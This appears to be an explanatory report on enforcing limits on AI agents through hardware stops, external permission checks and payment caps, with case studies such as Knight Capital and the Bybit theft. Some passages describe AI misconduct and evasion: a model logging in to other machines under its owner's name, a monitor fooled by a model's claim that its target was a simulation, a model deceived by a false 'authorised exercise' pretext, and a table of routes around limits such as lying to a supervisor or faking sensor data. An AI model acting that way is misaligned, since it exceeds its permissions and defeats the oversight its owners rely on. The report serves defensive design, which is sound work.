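*S* is the minimum distance between the edge of the monitored area and the danger. *K* is the speed at which a person approaches, which the standard takes as 1,600 millimetres per second for walking. *T* is the total time from detecting the person until the machine stops. *C* allows for how far someone can reach before the sensor detects them. For a scanner that monitors a horizontal area at height *H*, *C* is 1,200 − 0.4*H* millimetres, with a minimum of 850.

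For a scanner 300 millimetres above the floor, *C* is 1,080 millimetres. If the scanner and its relay respond in 0.1 seconds and the robot takes another 0.5 seconds to stop, the minimum distance is 1,600 × 0.6 + 1,080 = 2,040 millimetres, or about 2 metres.

| Situation | Total time to stop | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| Robot stops as designed | 0.6 seconds | 2.0 metres |
| Heavier load or worn brake adds 0.3 seconds | 0.9 seconds | 2.5 metres |
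| Stop signal goes through an AI model that takes 5 seconds to respond | 5.6 seconds | 10.0 metres |

The last row shows why a stop signal should not wait for a model to reason about it. The middle row shows a less obvious danger, which is that an agent may pick up a heavier part or move the arm faster, so the robot needs longer to stop than the engineer assumed. A person entering the area at the same distance as before would then reach the arm while it was still moving. ISO 10218 lists safety functions that limit a robot's stopping time and distance, so the figures in the calculation hold whatever the agent requests. The calculation covers only the robot's own movement, not a part that flies out of its gripper.

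### When cutting the power makes things worse

A walking humanoid robot, unlike an arm bolted to the floor, needs power to stay upright. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* explains that the simplest emergency stop, which cuts power to the motors at once, can make the robot fall, which may be more dangerous than the original hazard.

If a humanoid robot 1.7 metres tall toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the ground at roughly 7 metres per second, or 25 kilometres an hour. A real robot would probably crumple as it fell, but it could still seriously injure a child or a person kneeling beside it.

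A safer stop would have the robot kneel or sit before its motors lose power. The motors, balance sensors and control software would have to keep working for a second or more after someone presses the button, so the stop would depend partly on the kind of software it was meant to override. A designer can reduce this dependence by putting the kneeling routine in a separate controller that the agent cannot change, or by making the robot low and light enough to fall harmlessly. In a factory, people can also stay farther from the robot than its height.

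Existing standards don't cover this problem well. Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety* explains that balancing and falling fit neither the rules for robots in enclosures nor those for driverless trucks. An international working group therefore began a separate standard in July 2025, on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta, which takes part in it. ISO now has a committee draft, 25785-1, for robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". It covers two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots in workplaces closed to the public, but not robots in homes or in the air. A second part will cover how companies install and use the covered robots.

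A study group of the engineering body IEEE has proposed what stability standards for humanoid robots should cover. According to The Robot Report, the group wants numerical measures of stability, common test methods, ways to predict the risk of a fall, and rules for how a robot should behave when it falls. These proposals do not yet give buyers a finished standard for judging whether a humanoid's stop button makes people nearby safer.

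Cutting power can also be dangerous for aircraft. A small drone that loses power to its rotors at 50 metres reaches about 30 metres per second before it hits the ground, ignoring air resistance. A parachute works without the flight software once it opens, but it needs enough height to open, and the drone may drift into a road. Many drones can instead land themselves or return to their starting point, but this relies on working sensors and software. No single switch position is safe at every moment for these machines, so a designer has to provide a safe sequence of actions.

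*Ensuring Safe Physical AI in Urban Mobility via Hazard-Informed Synthesized Envelopes* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) proposes checking a model's commands to a road vehicle against a "safety envelope", the range of conditions in which the vehicle can operate safely. One rule might require the vehicle to stop before a crossing if a pedestrian would reach the crossing within two seconds. The system would change or reject a command that broke the rule. If the safety margin got too small, it would hand control to a separate, verified program that brakes or carries out another low-risk manoeuvre. Odinokov and Yavorskiy are still building a proof of concept.

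This proposal's weak point is that another model would learn the envelope from simulated dangers. If that model failed to recognise a pedestrian, the pedestrian would not trigger a handover of control. According to the proposal, delivery robots on pavements stay safe partly by moving very slowly. A low top speed protects people less selectively, but it works even when the robot has not detected them.

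### Putting permission outside the model

Several research groups want to separate the part of a system that plans an agent's actions from the part that permits them. In *PhyAgentOS*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built and tested a version for robots. The planning model and the program that operates the robot run as separate processes and exchange written files. Before and during a task, other parts of the system check that the plan suits the robot, apply limits specific to that robot, and monitor a "heartbeat", a regular signal showing that a program is still running.

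Liu and colleagues tried their system on more than 19 types of robot, some simulated and some physical, which is good evidence that one design can work with very different machines. Their main benchmarks measured planning and task completion, not how often the safety checks would stop a dangerous command. A heartbeat can reveal that a program has frozen, but not that it is carrying out a terrible plan, because the program keeps sending the signal as usual.

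*Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) proposes putting the permission check in a programmable chip. Agents would send the chip short messages giving the sender, subject, urgency and expiry time of each request. The chip would release an action only if the right approvals had arrived in time. Simpler circuits next to the motors would limit thrust and other outputs, whatever the chip had approved. The paper describes itself as a conceptual contribution and includes no complete prototype or performance measurements.

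The chip would check only the message it receives, so if an agent labelled a dangerous manoeuvre as routine, the chip would process it as routine. Engineers can also reprogram this type of chip, so the update route needs protection. The circuits beside the motors don't depend on correct labels or updates, so they would be the stronger limit in this design.

A 2026 article by Burak Oktenli for West Point's Modern War Institute applies the idea to military command. American policy requires that commanders be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but Oktenli argues that it provides no mechanism to guarantee this. An autonomous system may finish an action before its supervisor can respond. An opponent may also use deception to get around a model's restraints, as attackers did in a 2025 cyber intrusion by telling a model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive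 exercise.

Oktenli, who writes in a personal capacity, proposes three requirements:

- A mechanism outside the model decides whether an action has permission, preferably with a hardware component that the system cannot control.
- Before a high-stakes action, the system waits for a limited time and aborts if permission has not arrived.
- The amount of autonomy depends on the target, so a drone might reposition itself freely but need a person's approval to strike near protected civilian sites.

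The second requirement makes inaction the safe state, as a permissive action link does by keeping a weapon locked until it receives the code. This works well for an attack on a building, which can usually wait, but much less well for intercepting an incoming missile, because the delay could kill the people the system is defending.

The third requirement depends on who classifies the target. If the model's own camera system misclassifies a school as a warehouse, the model's output has in effect granted the permission. The classification would need to come from another source, such as a map of protected sites that commanders prepared in advance. Such a map would still miss a school that had moved into a warehouse the week before.

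### Harm from actions that are each permitted

Fixed thresholds work best when harm depends on one quantity, such as speed, force or temperature, that a sensor can measure in time to prevent the harm. They work badly when the harm comes from a combination of actions or from the circumstances. Oktenli makes this point about military systems, where a series of acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable result, but it also applies to a school laboratory.

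| Harm | Does one command break a limit? | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A robot arm swings too fast | Yes | A speed limit in the robot's safety controller |
| Twenty permitted X-ray exposures ruin a sample | No | A counter that adds up the exposures |
| A pump delivers a permitted dose twice | No | A record of deliveries, or a small supply |
| Two permitted chemicals release a poisonous gas | No | Keeping them in separate machines |
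| A robot hands a knife to a toddler | No | A locked drawer |

An agent could easily cause a double dose. It asks a pump to deliver 5 millilitres, gets no reply because the network has failed, and asks again, but the pump has received both requests. Du and colleagues warn that an unanswered request may still have gone through, and recommend checking the machine's own records before repeating it. A reservoir that holds only 5 millilitres would prevent the second dose even if the agent didn't check.

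Chemicals are harder to limit because the number of combinations grows quickly. A laboratory robot might be allowed to use bleach and allowed to use an acid, but mixing the two can release chlorine. With 50 chemicals there are 1,225 possible pairs, which a chemist could check against published tables. There are also 19,600 possible groups of three, and temperature, concentration and the order of mixing can all matter.

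A designer can limit the harm without predicting every reaction. Storing acids and bleach in machines that cannot exchange containers keeps the agent from mixing them, just as a railway interlock prevents conflicting signals. Small bottles limit how much gas any mistake can release, and a fume cupboard removes the gas. A gas detector can stop the robot and raise an alarm, but this doesn't stop a reaction that has already begun.

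Alt and colleagues give the example of a robot handing a knife to a toddler. The robot may move slowly and release the handle gently, staying within its force and speed limits. The same movement would be helpful if the robot were handing the knife to an adult cook. To tell the two cases apart, a safety system would have to recognise the small child and the knife and predict what might happen next. That would probably require another AI model, which would make errors of its own.

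ISO 10218's force and pressure limits apply to what a robot does to a person. They don't cover what the person then does with an object the robot hands over, such as a knife. Alt and colleagues are right about this gap, but they overstate slightly when they argue that existing safety standards cover only immediate harm on impact, since ISO 10218 also has clauses on heat, fire and lasers.

In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in AI systems with physical bodies, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that an instruction can contain no harmful language and still lead to a dangerous action. A filter on an agent's text could therefore miss the danger in "Pass her the knife." Feng and colleagues recommend checking each planned action against the robot's physical constraints and adding hardware safeguards to block unsafe commands. These measures would stop a robot from swinging the knife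 at speed, but they would not stop it from handing the knife over unless the check also took account of who was there.

When a danger cannot be measured, the designer can block the machine's access to the tools that could cause harm. For example, a locked drawer keeps knives away from a kitchen robot as well as a child, but it also makes the robot much less useful. Whether the lock is worthwhile depends on who uses the kitchen. A restaurant with no children in its kitchen could reasonably leave the drawer unlocked.

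Human approval can help with the remaining cases if the person sees enough of the plan. Someone who approves "add 20 millilitres from bottle 7" and, ten minutes later, "add 20 millilitres from bottle 12" may never notice that the bottles contain bleach and acid. They would be much more likely to notice if the agent submitted the full list of ingredients and steps at the start. The machine would then have to accept only the approved list, and the agent would need new approval to change it. This would reduce the agent's ability to adjust an experiment while it runs, which is part of its value in a laboratory.

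## Limiting an AI agent's use of money

A speed limit on a robot can act on its motor, but a mechanical stop cannot block a payment because a payment is only a change in bank records. The payer's bank subtracts a sum from one account, and the payee's bank adds it to another.

The interlock on an agent's spending is usually a program that someone else runs. A bank's ledger is software and can have bugs, but an agent on a customer's computer cannot edit it. The bank's refusal of a payment therefore works as a non-software limit, while a $100 spending cap in the agent's own program does not.

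### Five limits on payments

| Limit | Who enforces it | Could the agent change it? | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefunded account that cannot go below zero | The bank or card issuer | Only if it can add money or switch on an overdraft | Any payment up to the balance |
| Spending cap | A bank or card network | Only if it can use the login that sets the cap | Payments under the cap, or by another route |
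| Delay before paying a new payee | The bank, or the program that holds the money | Only if it can shorten the delay | Payments to existing payees, and any that nobody notices in time |
| Approval by several people | The bank or wallet program | Only if it controls enough approvals or can add approvers | A request that misleads all of them |
| Signing device with a button | The device | Only if it can alter the device's firmware | A request whose content the screen does not display |

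A prefunded account is the simplest way to cap an agent's spending. Like the supply vessel that feeds the solvent tank, it limits the damage to what it holds. Some prepaid balances can still go negative, because a hotel or petrol station may check a card for one amount and later charge a larger one, so owners should check the card's terms.

A spending cap limits how much an agent can spend while the money stays in a larger account. Companies already put caps on employees' cards. Visa's *Getting Started*, a guide to its fraud controls for business cards, lists rules on spending, type of merchant, location and business hours. A company could give an agent a card with the same rules. It should keep the login for changing those rules away from the agent, because the agent could otherwise raise its own cap.

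A delay on payments to new payees gives people time to stop a bad payment, but only if they are notified of the new payee through a channel the agent doesn't control. An agent that sorts its owner's email might file the bank's warning as spam. The delay also has to apply to changes to the payment rules. Otherwise the agent could cut the delay to zero and pay the new account the same day.

Requiring several approvals works like splitting a weapon's code between officers, since no one can act alone. A signing device comes closest to a physical interlock. It keeps a secret cryptographic key in a small separate computer and signs an order only after someone presses a button on its case. Software can request a signature repeatedly but cannot press the button, so a person must be present, though that person may not understand the order.

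Refusing a payment can also do harm, for example if an insurance policy lapses. Most payments can wait a day, though, so an owner can usually set stricter limits on an agent's use of money than an aircraft designer can set on thrust reversers.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about 10 per cent of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs sent mistaken orders for about 45 minutes, which cost the firm more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, described what happened in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

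The program, SMARS, took in customers' orders and split them into smaller ones for exchanges and other trading venues. It ran on eight servers. The fault took nine years to develop:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it from sending more orders once a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg.
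3. In July 2012, Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. This code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on.
4. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.
5. On 1 August, orders with the flag set reached the servers. Seven handled them correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its counter no longer worked.

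Power Peg turned 212 small customer orders into millions of orders, which led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 of the stocks and, in the other 74, sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back.

Staff could have caught the fault before the market opened. From about 8.01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

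When trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that Knight used partly for trades its systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to any automatic control over its orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or sound an alarm, so whoever was watching had to know the limit already. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy.

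Engineers tried to find the fault while SMARS was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Power Peg was still on those servers too, and the next orders switched it on. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

A person watching a screen could not have replaced an automatic cut-off. Knight built up $6.65 billion of positions in about 2,700 seconds, an average of nearly $2.5 million a second. At that rate, it would have passed the $2 million limit within the first second. A limit for the whole firm would have needed to be much higher, but even one of $100 million would have stopped the orders after about 40 seconds.

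Knight checked orders before they reached SMARS, but those checks could not catch an error that SMARS introduced. Knight could have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it, a control the SEC mentions, and even a crude count would have revealed the problem.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data from a weekend exercise to quote real prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system without checking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. Yet Knight knew how to build an automatic shutdown, because one of its trading groups already had one for certain strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

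### The market access rule and trading halts

The SEC had adopted its market access rule, 15c3-5, in November 2010. The rule covers brokers with direct access to exchanges and requires them to have controls reasonably designed to:

- block orders that would take a customer or the broker over a pre-set credit or capital threshold
- block orders that are duplicates or whose price or size looks wrong

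A broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

Both kinds of block have to work before an order reaches the market. Knight's main monitoring tool tracked positions after each trade, so it could not have met this requirement however closely staff watched it. Knight's position limits also left out unfilled orders it had already sent. Under a limit like that, an agent could send ten orders for $1 million each before the first one counted. A sound limit reserves the money for each order as soon as the agent sends it.

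With narrow exceptions, the rule also gives the broker exclusive control of these checks, so a customer's trading program cannot loosen them. The separation between program and limit is weaker when the faulty program is the broker's own, as at Knight, because one firm then runs both.

Five months before the accident, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule. It did not state that the firm's controls complied, which the SEC accepted was an unintended drafting error. More seriously, the reviews behind the certificate had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the agency's first enforcement action under the rule. One lesson in the law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* is that brokers need controls that halt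 a system when it behaves abnormally.

Exchanges have their own trips. If the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, American exchanges stop share trading for 15 minutes, unless the day is nearly over. They stop it again at 13 per cent, and at 20 per cent they close for the day. Separate rules pause trading in a single stock when its price moves too far from its recent average.

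No trader's software can switch these halts off, but they respond to prices, not to one firm's losses. In 37 of the stocks, Knight did more than half the trading and the price moved by more than 10 per cent. Its effect on many of the others was smaller, so a halt triggered by price would have had little to detect.

A trading halt is not a safe state either. Someone who owns shares when trading stops cannot sell them, and the shares may be worth less when it resumes. Similarly, Knight still held billions of dollars in unwanted positions after it stopped SMARS. Cutting off a trading agent prevents new mistakes, but a person then has to decide what to do with the positions it leaves.

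### What the Bybit signers could not see

Knight had no effective limit on orders at the last point before they reached the market. Bybit, a Dubai-based cryptocurrency exchange, lost three times as much as Knight even though it required several people to approve its largest transfers on signing devices.

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.46 billion of the cryptocurrency ether from Bybit's "cold wallet", a store of funds whose keys stay offline. According to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), at least three people had to approve each transaction. They prepared and reviewed transactions on a web page run by another company, Safe{Wallet}.

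The thieves broke into the computer of a Safe{Wallet} developer and altered the web page so that it behaved differently only for Bybit. The signers saw a routine transfer to the exchange's everyday wallet, but their devices received a request to replace the program that controlled the cold wallet with one the thieves had written. The signers approved it, which let the thieves empty the wallet without stealing the signers' keys.

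Accounts differ on how much the signers were at fault. In Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, an investigator from the analytics company Chainalysis says the signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the signing device. In *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits puts more weight on the equipment, because many signing devices cannot display everything a request will do.

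The equipment seems the better explanation. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed what a signer might have seen, and both the real and false requests were mostly long strings of characters. A careful signer could easily have missed the most important difference, a single field in which the false request had the same value as a genuine request Bybit had approved a month earlier.

Requiring several approvals added little protection because every signer relied on the same altered page. Trail of Bits recommends checking each transaction on a separate computer and comparing the resulting code, character by character, with the one on the signing device. This would probably have exposed the false request, but it is tedious, and people who do it for months without finding anything are likely to start skipping it.

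A wallet with fewer functions would have made the signers' job easier. Rivas and colleagues point out that Bybit needed only ordinary transfers. A wallet built only for those could have displayed each one in readable form and would not have needed the command that the thieves exploited. They also suggest having a separate service check transactions against fixed policies.

Trail of Bits adds that Bybit could have delayed transfers or restricted where the money could go. These rules would have had to cover changes to the wallet as well as payments, because the thieves began by replacing the wallet's program. That replacement would also have removed any delay written into the program.

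An agent that prepares payments for approval can be in the same position as that web page. If the agent writes the summary that approvers read, one false line can be enough to mislead them all. The signing device should therefore take the payee and amount from the order itself and display them in words that a person can check.

### How the agent payment schemes set limits

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open set of rules for purchases by agents, in September 2025. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards, is now taking over its development. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* treats every agent as a potential attacker, on the grounds that nobody can yet reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in something it reads, such as a web page.

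One example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is a request to buy two concert tickets for no more than $1,000 while the buyer is away. The purchase would work roughly like this:

1. The agent drafts a "mandate", a document that lists limits such as the maximum price, the permitted sellers and an expiry time.
2. A trusted screen displays the mandate. The buyer approves it, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the screen's software signs it.
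3. The agent finds tickets, and the seller signs a record of exactly what is in the basket and what it costs.
4. The agent signs a second mandate for that basket.
5. The company that supplies the payment details compares the two mandates and releases a payment credential only if the purchase is within the limits. The seller checks the basket, and its payment processor checks the credential.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* does not allow the trusted screen to use an AI model, which addresses part of the weakness at Bybit. It also requires fixed code to do all the checking, even at a company that uses a model for other work. These rules limit how much a misled agent can spend, but they cannot make it choose well, so it could still spend the full $1,000 on terrible seats.

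AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines limits on the price, the total budget, the number and frequency of payments, the payees and the dates. In its main example, an agent is allowed to spend up to $200 at one named shop within an hour, and spends $199. The page defines the maximum price as a whole number of cents, but another of its examples gives 100.50. If one program wrote a limit in cents and another read it as dollars, the agent could spend 100 times too much.

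AP2 is weaker when an agent tries to use one permission several times. A misled agent might sign for $1,000 baskets at five permitted sellers at once, committing the buyer to $5,000. Under the security rules, the part of the agent that runs on a model is supposed to avoid this, which is inconsistent with a design that treats agents as attackers. The rules allow payment companies to reject the overlapping requests but do not require it. The wider documentation suggests having fixed code check each mandate before the agent's key can sign it, which is much better, provided the agent cannot change the code or get at the key.

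AP2 also allows one company to play several or all of the roles. A company that supplies the agent, the trusted screen and the payment details would be enforcing the limits on its own product. Buyers should find out whether anyone else checks the payment.

Card networks can enforce the limit further from the agent. In Visa Intelligent Commerce, an agent obtains a payment credential for a specific amount and merchant. Visa checks that the agent's request matches the instruction the cardholder authenticated, and then that the merchant's charge matches the request. According to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*, users can set dollar limits, merchant categories or approval prompts, which load directly into VisaNet, Visa's payment processing network. A Bank of America developer guide lists a maximum amount and an expiry time as required fields for each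 purchase instruction.

An agent cannot edit VisaNet, but it may be able to pay some other way. Under Visa's terms for a related business product, the product's controls work only on Visa-branded cards whose transactions go through VisaNet. If the agent also has the owner's bank login, it can make a transfer that these controls do not check. A newer Visa product also covers other networks' cards, and The Paypers' *Visa launches Intelligent Commerce Connect for agentic payments* describes it as a pilot with wider release expected during 2026.

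Mastercard (2025) launched its own scheme, Agent Pay, in April 2025. It gives agents "Agentic Tokens" that stand in for the card number. *Mastercard Agent Pay Explained*, a page by Eco, another payments company, says each token has explicit limits and expires after a short session. It compares them to the tokens ChatGPT's checkout uses, which come from the payment company Stripe and work only with a particular merchant.

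Mastercard has also published an open specification, described in its *Verifiable Intent*, for proving what a customer authorised. It developed the specification with Google, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google*. This proof helps settle disputes, but it prevents a loss only if someone checks it before paying. In a report, Mastercard describes the decisive challenge as "translating delegated intent into enforceable constraints before money moves". According to the same report, only one person in ten is willing to let an agent complete a purchase autonomously.

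In these documents, the companies describe how the checks should work but don't report how often they stop a bad payment. An owner relying on one of these schemes should test it by asking the agent to make a small purchase just over the limit.

### A bound on the loss

As with a spill from the solvent tank, an owner can calculate the worst loss from a prefunded account without knowing how often the agent makes mistakes:

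*maximum loss = opening balance + daily refill × days until detection*

If an agent's account starts with $500 and receives $200 a day, and the owner takes three days to notice a problem and freeze the account, the agent can lose at most $500 + $200 × 3 = $1,100.

The number of days before the owner notices is the least certain part of the bound. If the owner takes 30 days, the bound rises to $6,500. An agent that writes the owner's spending summaries could cause that delay, by mistake or on purpose. The owner can limit the loss by telling the bank to stop the refills after three days unless someone renews them. The loss from one unrenewed period then cannot exceed $1,100, even if nobody notices it.

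The wording of the refill order also affects how much the agent can spend. If the bank tops the account up to $500 every day instead of adding $200, the agent can spend $500 four times, for a total of $2,000.

The bound fails if the agent can lose money that was never in the account, or if the owner has not counted all the money coming in.

| What the agent can do | Example | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
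| Use credit | It pays with a credit card that has a $10,000 limit | $10,000, plus interest |
| Trade with borrowed money | It uses $1,100 to control $11,000 of shares, which fall by 30 per cent | $3,300 |
| Sign contracts | It signs a three-year lease at $500 a month | $18,000 |
| Spend income | Customers pay $3,000 a day into the account for three days | $10,100 |
| Use many accounts | The owner runs 40 agents, each with its own $1,100 bound | $44,000 |

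Visa accepts credit, debit and prepaid cards in Intelligent Commerce, so whether there is a balance that can run out depends on the card the owner chooses. An owner cannot tell from the name of a payment scheme whether credit is involved.

Some brokers automatically close a customer's trades before the losses exceed the deposit, but a price can jump past the point where the broker meant to close them. Selling borrowed shares is riskier because their price can rise without limit before the seller has to buy them back.

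A similar problem can occur inside a single account if each payee has a separate budget. With a budget of $200 per payee, going from one payee to ten raises the possible total from $200 to $2,000. The payments company Dakota addresses this in its rules for agents, which let an owner add a payee only if the agent's permission also has an overall limit on the amount or number of payments.

Contracts are the hardest of these cases because limits on payments don't control what an agent agrees to. A bank can refuse to pay the rent on a lease the agent signed, but the company may still owe it. The owner has to separately restrict the agent's power to sign contracts, for instance by denying the agent access to the company's electronic-signature account.

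## Judging whether a limit holds against a capable AI agent

An owner who has capped an agent's losses at $1,100 knows the most it can lose, however clever it is. An engineer can calculate a similar limit for a robot. If a motor and its gears can produce at most 2 newton-metres of torque and turn an arm half a metre long, then whatever commands the agent sends, the tip of the arm can exert a steady push of at most 4 newtons, about the weight of a tin of soup.

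Examples like these make the best case for hardware limits. Companies replace their models every few months and need to test each new one because it may produce plans the old one did not, but the motor does not need retesting. Its limit applies equally to an agent that has made a mistake, one that an attacker has misled, and one that is trying to do harm, so nobody has to work out which kind is sending the commands.

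A limit is capability-independent if it would hold no matter how capable the restrained system is. It is implementation-dependent if it holds only when people have built, configured and maintained it without exploitable flaws. Almost every real limit has parts of both kinds.

### What rests on physics and what rests on people

| Limit | What holds however able the agent is | What people have to get right |
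|---|---|---|
| Mechanical stop | The motor is too weak to push the arm through solid steel | The stop is in the right place, and nobody removes it or fits a stronger motor |
| Coded lock | Reasoning does not improve the odds of guessing a random number | The code is random, its holders keep it secret, and no path leads around the lock |
| Sensor condition | A working sensor responds only to what happens at the sensor | The sensor works, its signal arrives unaltered, and the agent cannot create the condition |
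| Spending cap | Payments from a fixed balance cannot add up to more than the balance | The bank allows no credit, counts each payment at once and keeps the agent out of the settings |

A robot's torque limit also needs checking, because software may set it. A motor's torque depends on its current, and on many robots a program in the motor drive limits that current. If the agent can change the program, the real limit is the torque the motor produces at the highest current its power supply can deliver, which may be several times greater. An empty bank account is an even weaker barrier, because the rule that nothing can be paid from it exists only in the bank's software.

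The odds of guessing a random 12-digit code depend on how many codes are possible, but a cryptographic signature, such as the one a payment device produces, relies on the assumption that nobody has a fast way to solve a certain mathematical problem. A very capable agent might find one, so the signature's security is not strictly independent of the agent's capability.

The risk that an agent bypasses a lock depends on how well it can search for flaws. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance that a lock's wiring contains a flaw, and a faulty control program would stumble on such a flaw 1 time in 1,000. The program then has a 1 in 20,000 chance of bypassing the lock, while an agent able to find any flaw that exists has a 1 in 20 chance. Estimates based on random failures do not account for deliberate search, so the owner has to reduce the chance that the flaw exists.

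### How far the nuclear comparison goes

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison often object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. This difference matters a great deal when designing a lock.

A warhead does not try to bypass its own stronglink. A thief might try to get past a weapon's safeguards, but Agnew thought a permissive action link mainly gave the owner time to recover the weapon. While it works, an AI agent has uninterrupted access to everything its limits leave open, and its owner usually wants it to keep trying when something fails. OpenAI tested new monitoring by replaying tasks in which one of its models had earlier misbehaved. In one case that the monitoring missed, which OpenAI rated low in severity, the model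 noticed that a resource was missing and began logging in to other machines under its owner's name.

The designers of a nuclear weapon also have only one function to prevent, and they can seal the small region that every route to it passes through. An agent that writes code, sends email and moves money has no such region. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* that it is difficult to identify all the capabilities, uses and risks of a general-purpose system. A weapon can also stay locked for almost its entire life, but an agent that is locked most of the time is not worth having.

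The comparison works much better for a single machine that the agent operates. A pump has one outlet and a beam has one trigger circuit, so an engineer can find the path every use must take and put a barrier there.

Unlike a weapon, an AI agent may help design or repair its own locks. Before a public release, OpenAI's staff use new models for real work, with access to the internet, the company's source code and its internal systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out the safeguards at each stage. According to a Japanese news account of that document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI treats this internal use as a major change in risk because a model's actions can directly affect the systems the company uses for development and operations. An agent that can edit the configuration of its own limit may weaken that limit by mistake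 while fixing something else.

Hatz argues that much of the nuclear comparison's value doesn't depend on the two technologies being alike. The comparison can supply concepts, help identify failed policies to avoid and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Ding (2024), which she reviews, considers whether rival countries could share "Permissive Action Links for AI". Ding found that sharing complex nuclear safety technology required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. The same difficulty would probably arise with AI, even if the locks worked.

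Ee and colleagues use the Goldsboro accident to argue for many layers of defence. This is sensible as long as no single agent, administrator or network can reach all the layers.

### Routes that a working limit leaves open

A limit can work perfectly and still fail to prevent the harm, because the agent reaches the same result some other way.

| Route | Hypothetical example | What would narrow it |
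|---|---|---|
| Another machine | The robot arm is slow, but the agent also controls a forklift | Limits on every machine the agent can reach |
| Many small permitted steps | The agent makes 100 payments of $90 under a cap of $100 each | A running total kept outside the agent |
| False sensor data | A scanner's signal passes through a computer that the agent controls | A direct wire from the scanner to the safety circuit |
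| Persuading whoever holds the code | The agent gives a supervisor a false reason to unlock a cabinet | A separate source of facts, and a supervisor who is free to refuse |

Persuasion can defeat an automatic monitor as well as a person. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught a serious incident involving its model Claude Mythos 5. One type, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the incident because it accepted the reasoning's claim that the target was a simulation. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. The monitor that failed, like the people who approved the Bybit transfer, relied on an account of the action from an unreliable source.

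### Limits with a mathematical proof

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), physicist Max Tegmark and computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed an ambitious answer to implementation flaws. They argued that people can control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves only if the hardware and software provably meet human requirements. Even a superintelligent system cannot do what mathematics or physics makes impossible.

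For a hypothetical drug pump, the method would work roughly like this:

1. Engineers write a requirement in a formal language, for example that the program never commands more than 5 millilitres in any hour.
2. An AI model, which nobody has to trust, writes the control program and a proof that it meets the requirement.
3. A small, simple program checks every line of the proof.
4. The pump's hardware runs the control program only if the check succeeds, and it erases its secret keys if someone opens the case.

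A proof can be extremely hard to find and still be easy to check. If the program could command more than 5 millilitres, no valid proof would exist, so no agent could produce one. The owner has to trust the requirement, the checker and the hardware, but not the agent.

Finding proofs is also becoming less of an obstacle. 日本時事新聞 mentions that OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

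Describing the physical world is harder. A proof applies to a mathematical model of the pump. Suppose the model assumes that each turn of the motor delivers 0.1 millilitres, so the program allows 50 turns, or 5 millilitres, an hour. If a nurse fits a tube that delivers twice as much per turn, the patient can get 10 millilitres an hour even though the proof is still valid. Engineers could add the tube to the model, but they would then have to consider wear, air bubbles and a second pump attached to the same patient. They can measure these only approximately, and they may leave out something important.

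*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that Tegmark helped to write, distinguishes verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). A proof is the strictest kind of verification, but it cannot show that the requirement itself is the right one. Some requirements are also very hard to write formally. For example, nobody has a formal definition of harm that would let a robot hand a knife to a cook but not to a toddler.

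The Therac-25 accidents show both the use and the limits of proof. Trying to prove that the machine's program always checked the turntable's position would have exposed the fault behind the 1987 overdose at Yakima. But a proof that the turntable matched the prescription on the screen would not have prevented the deaths at Tyler, because the two did match there.

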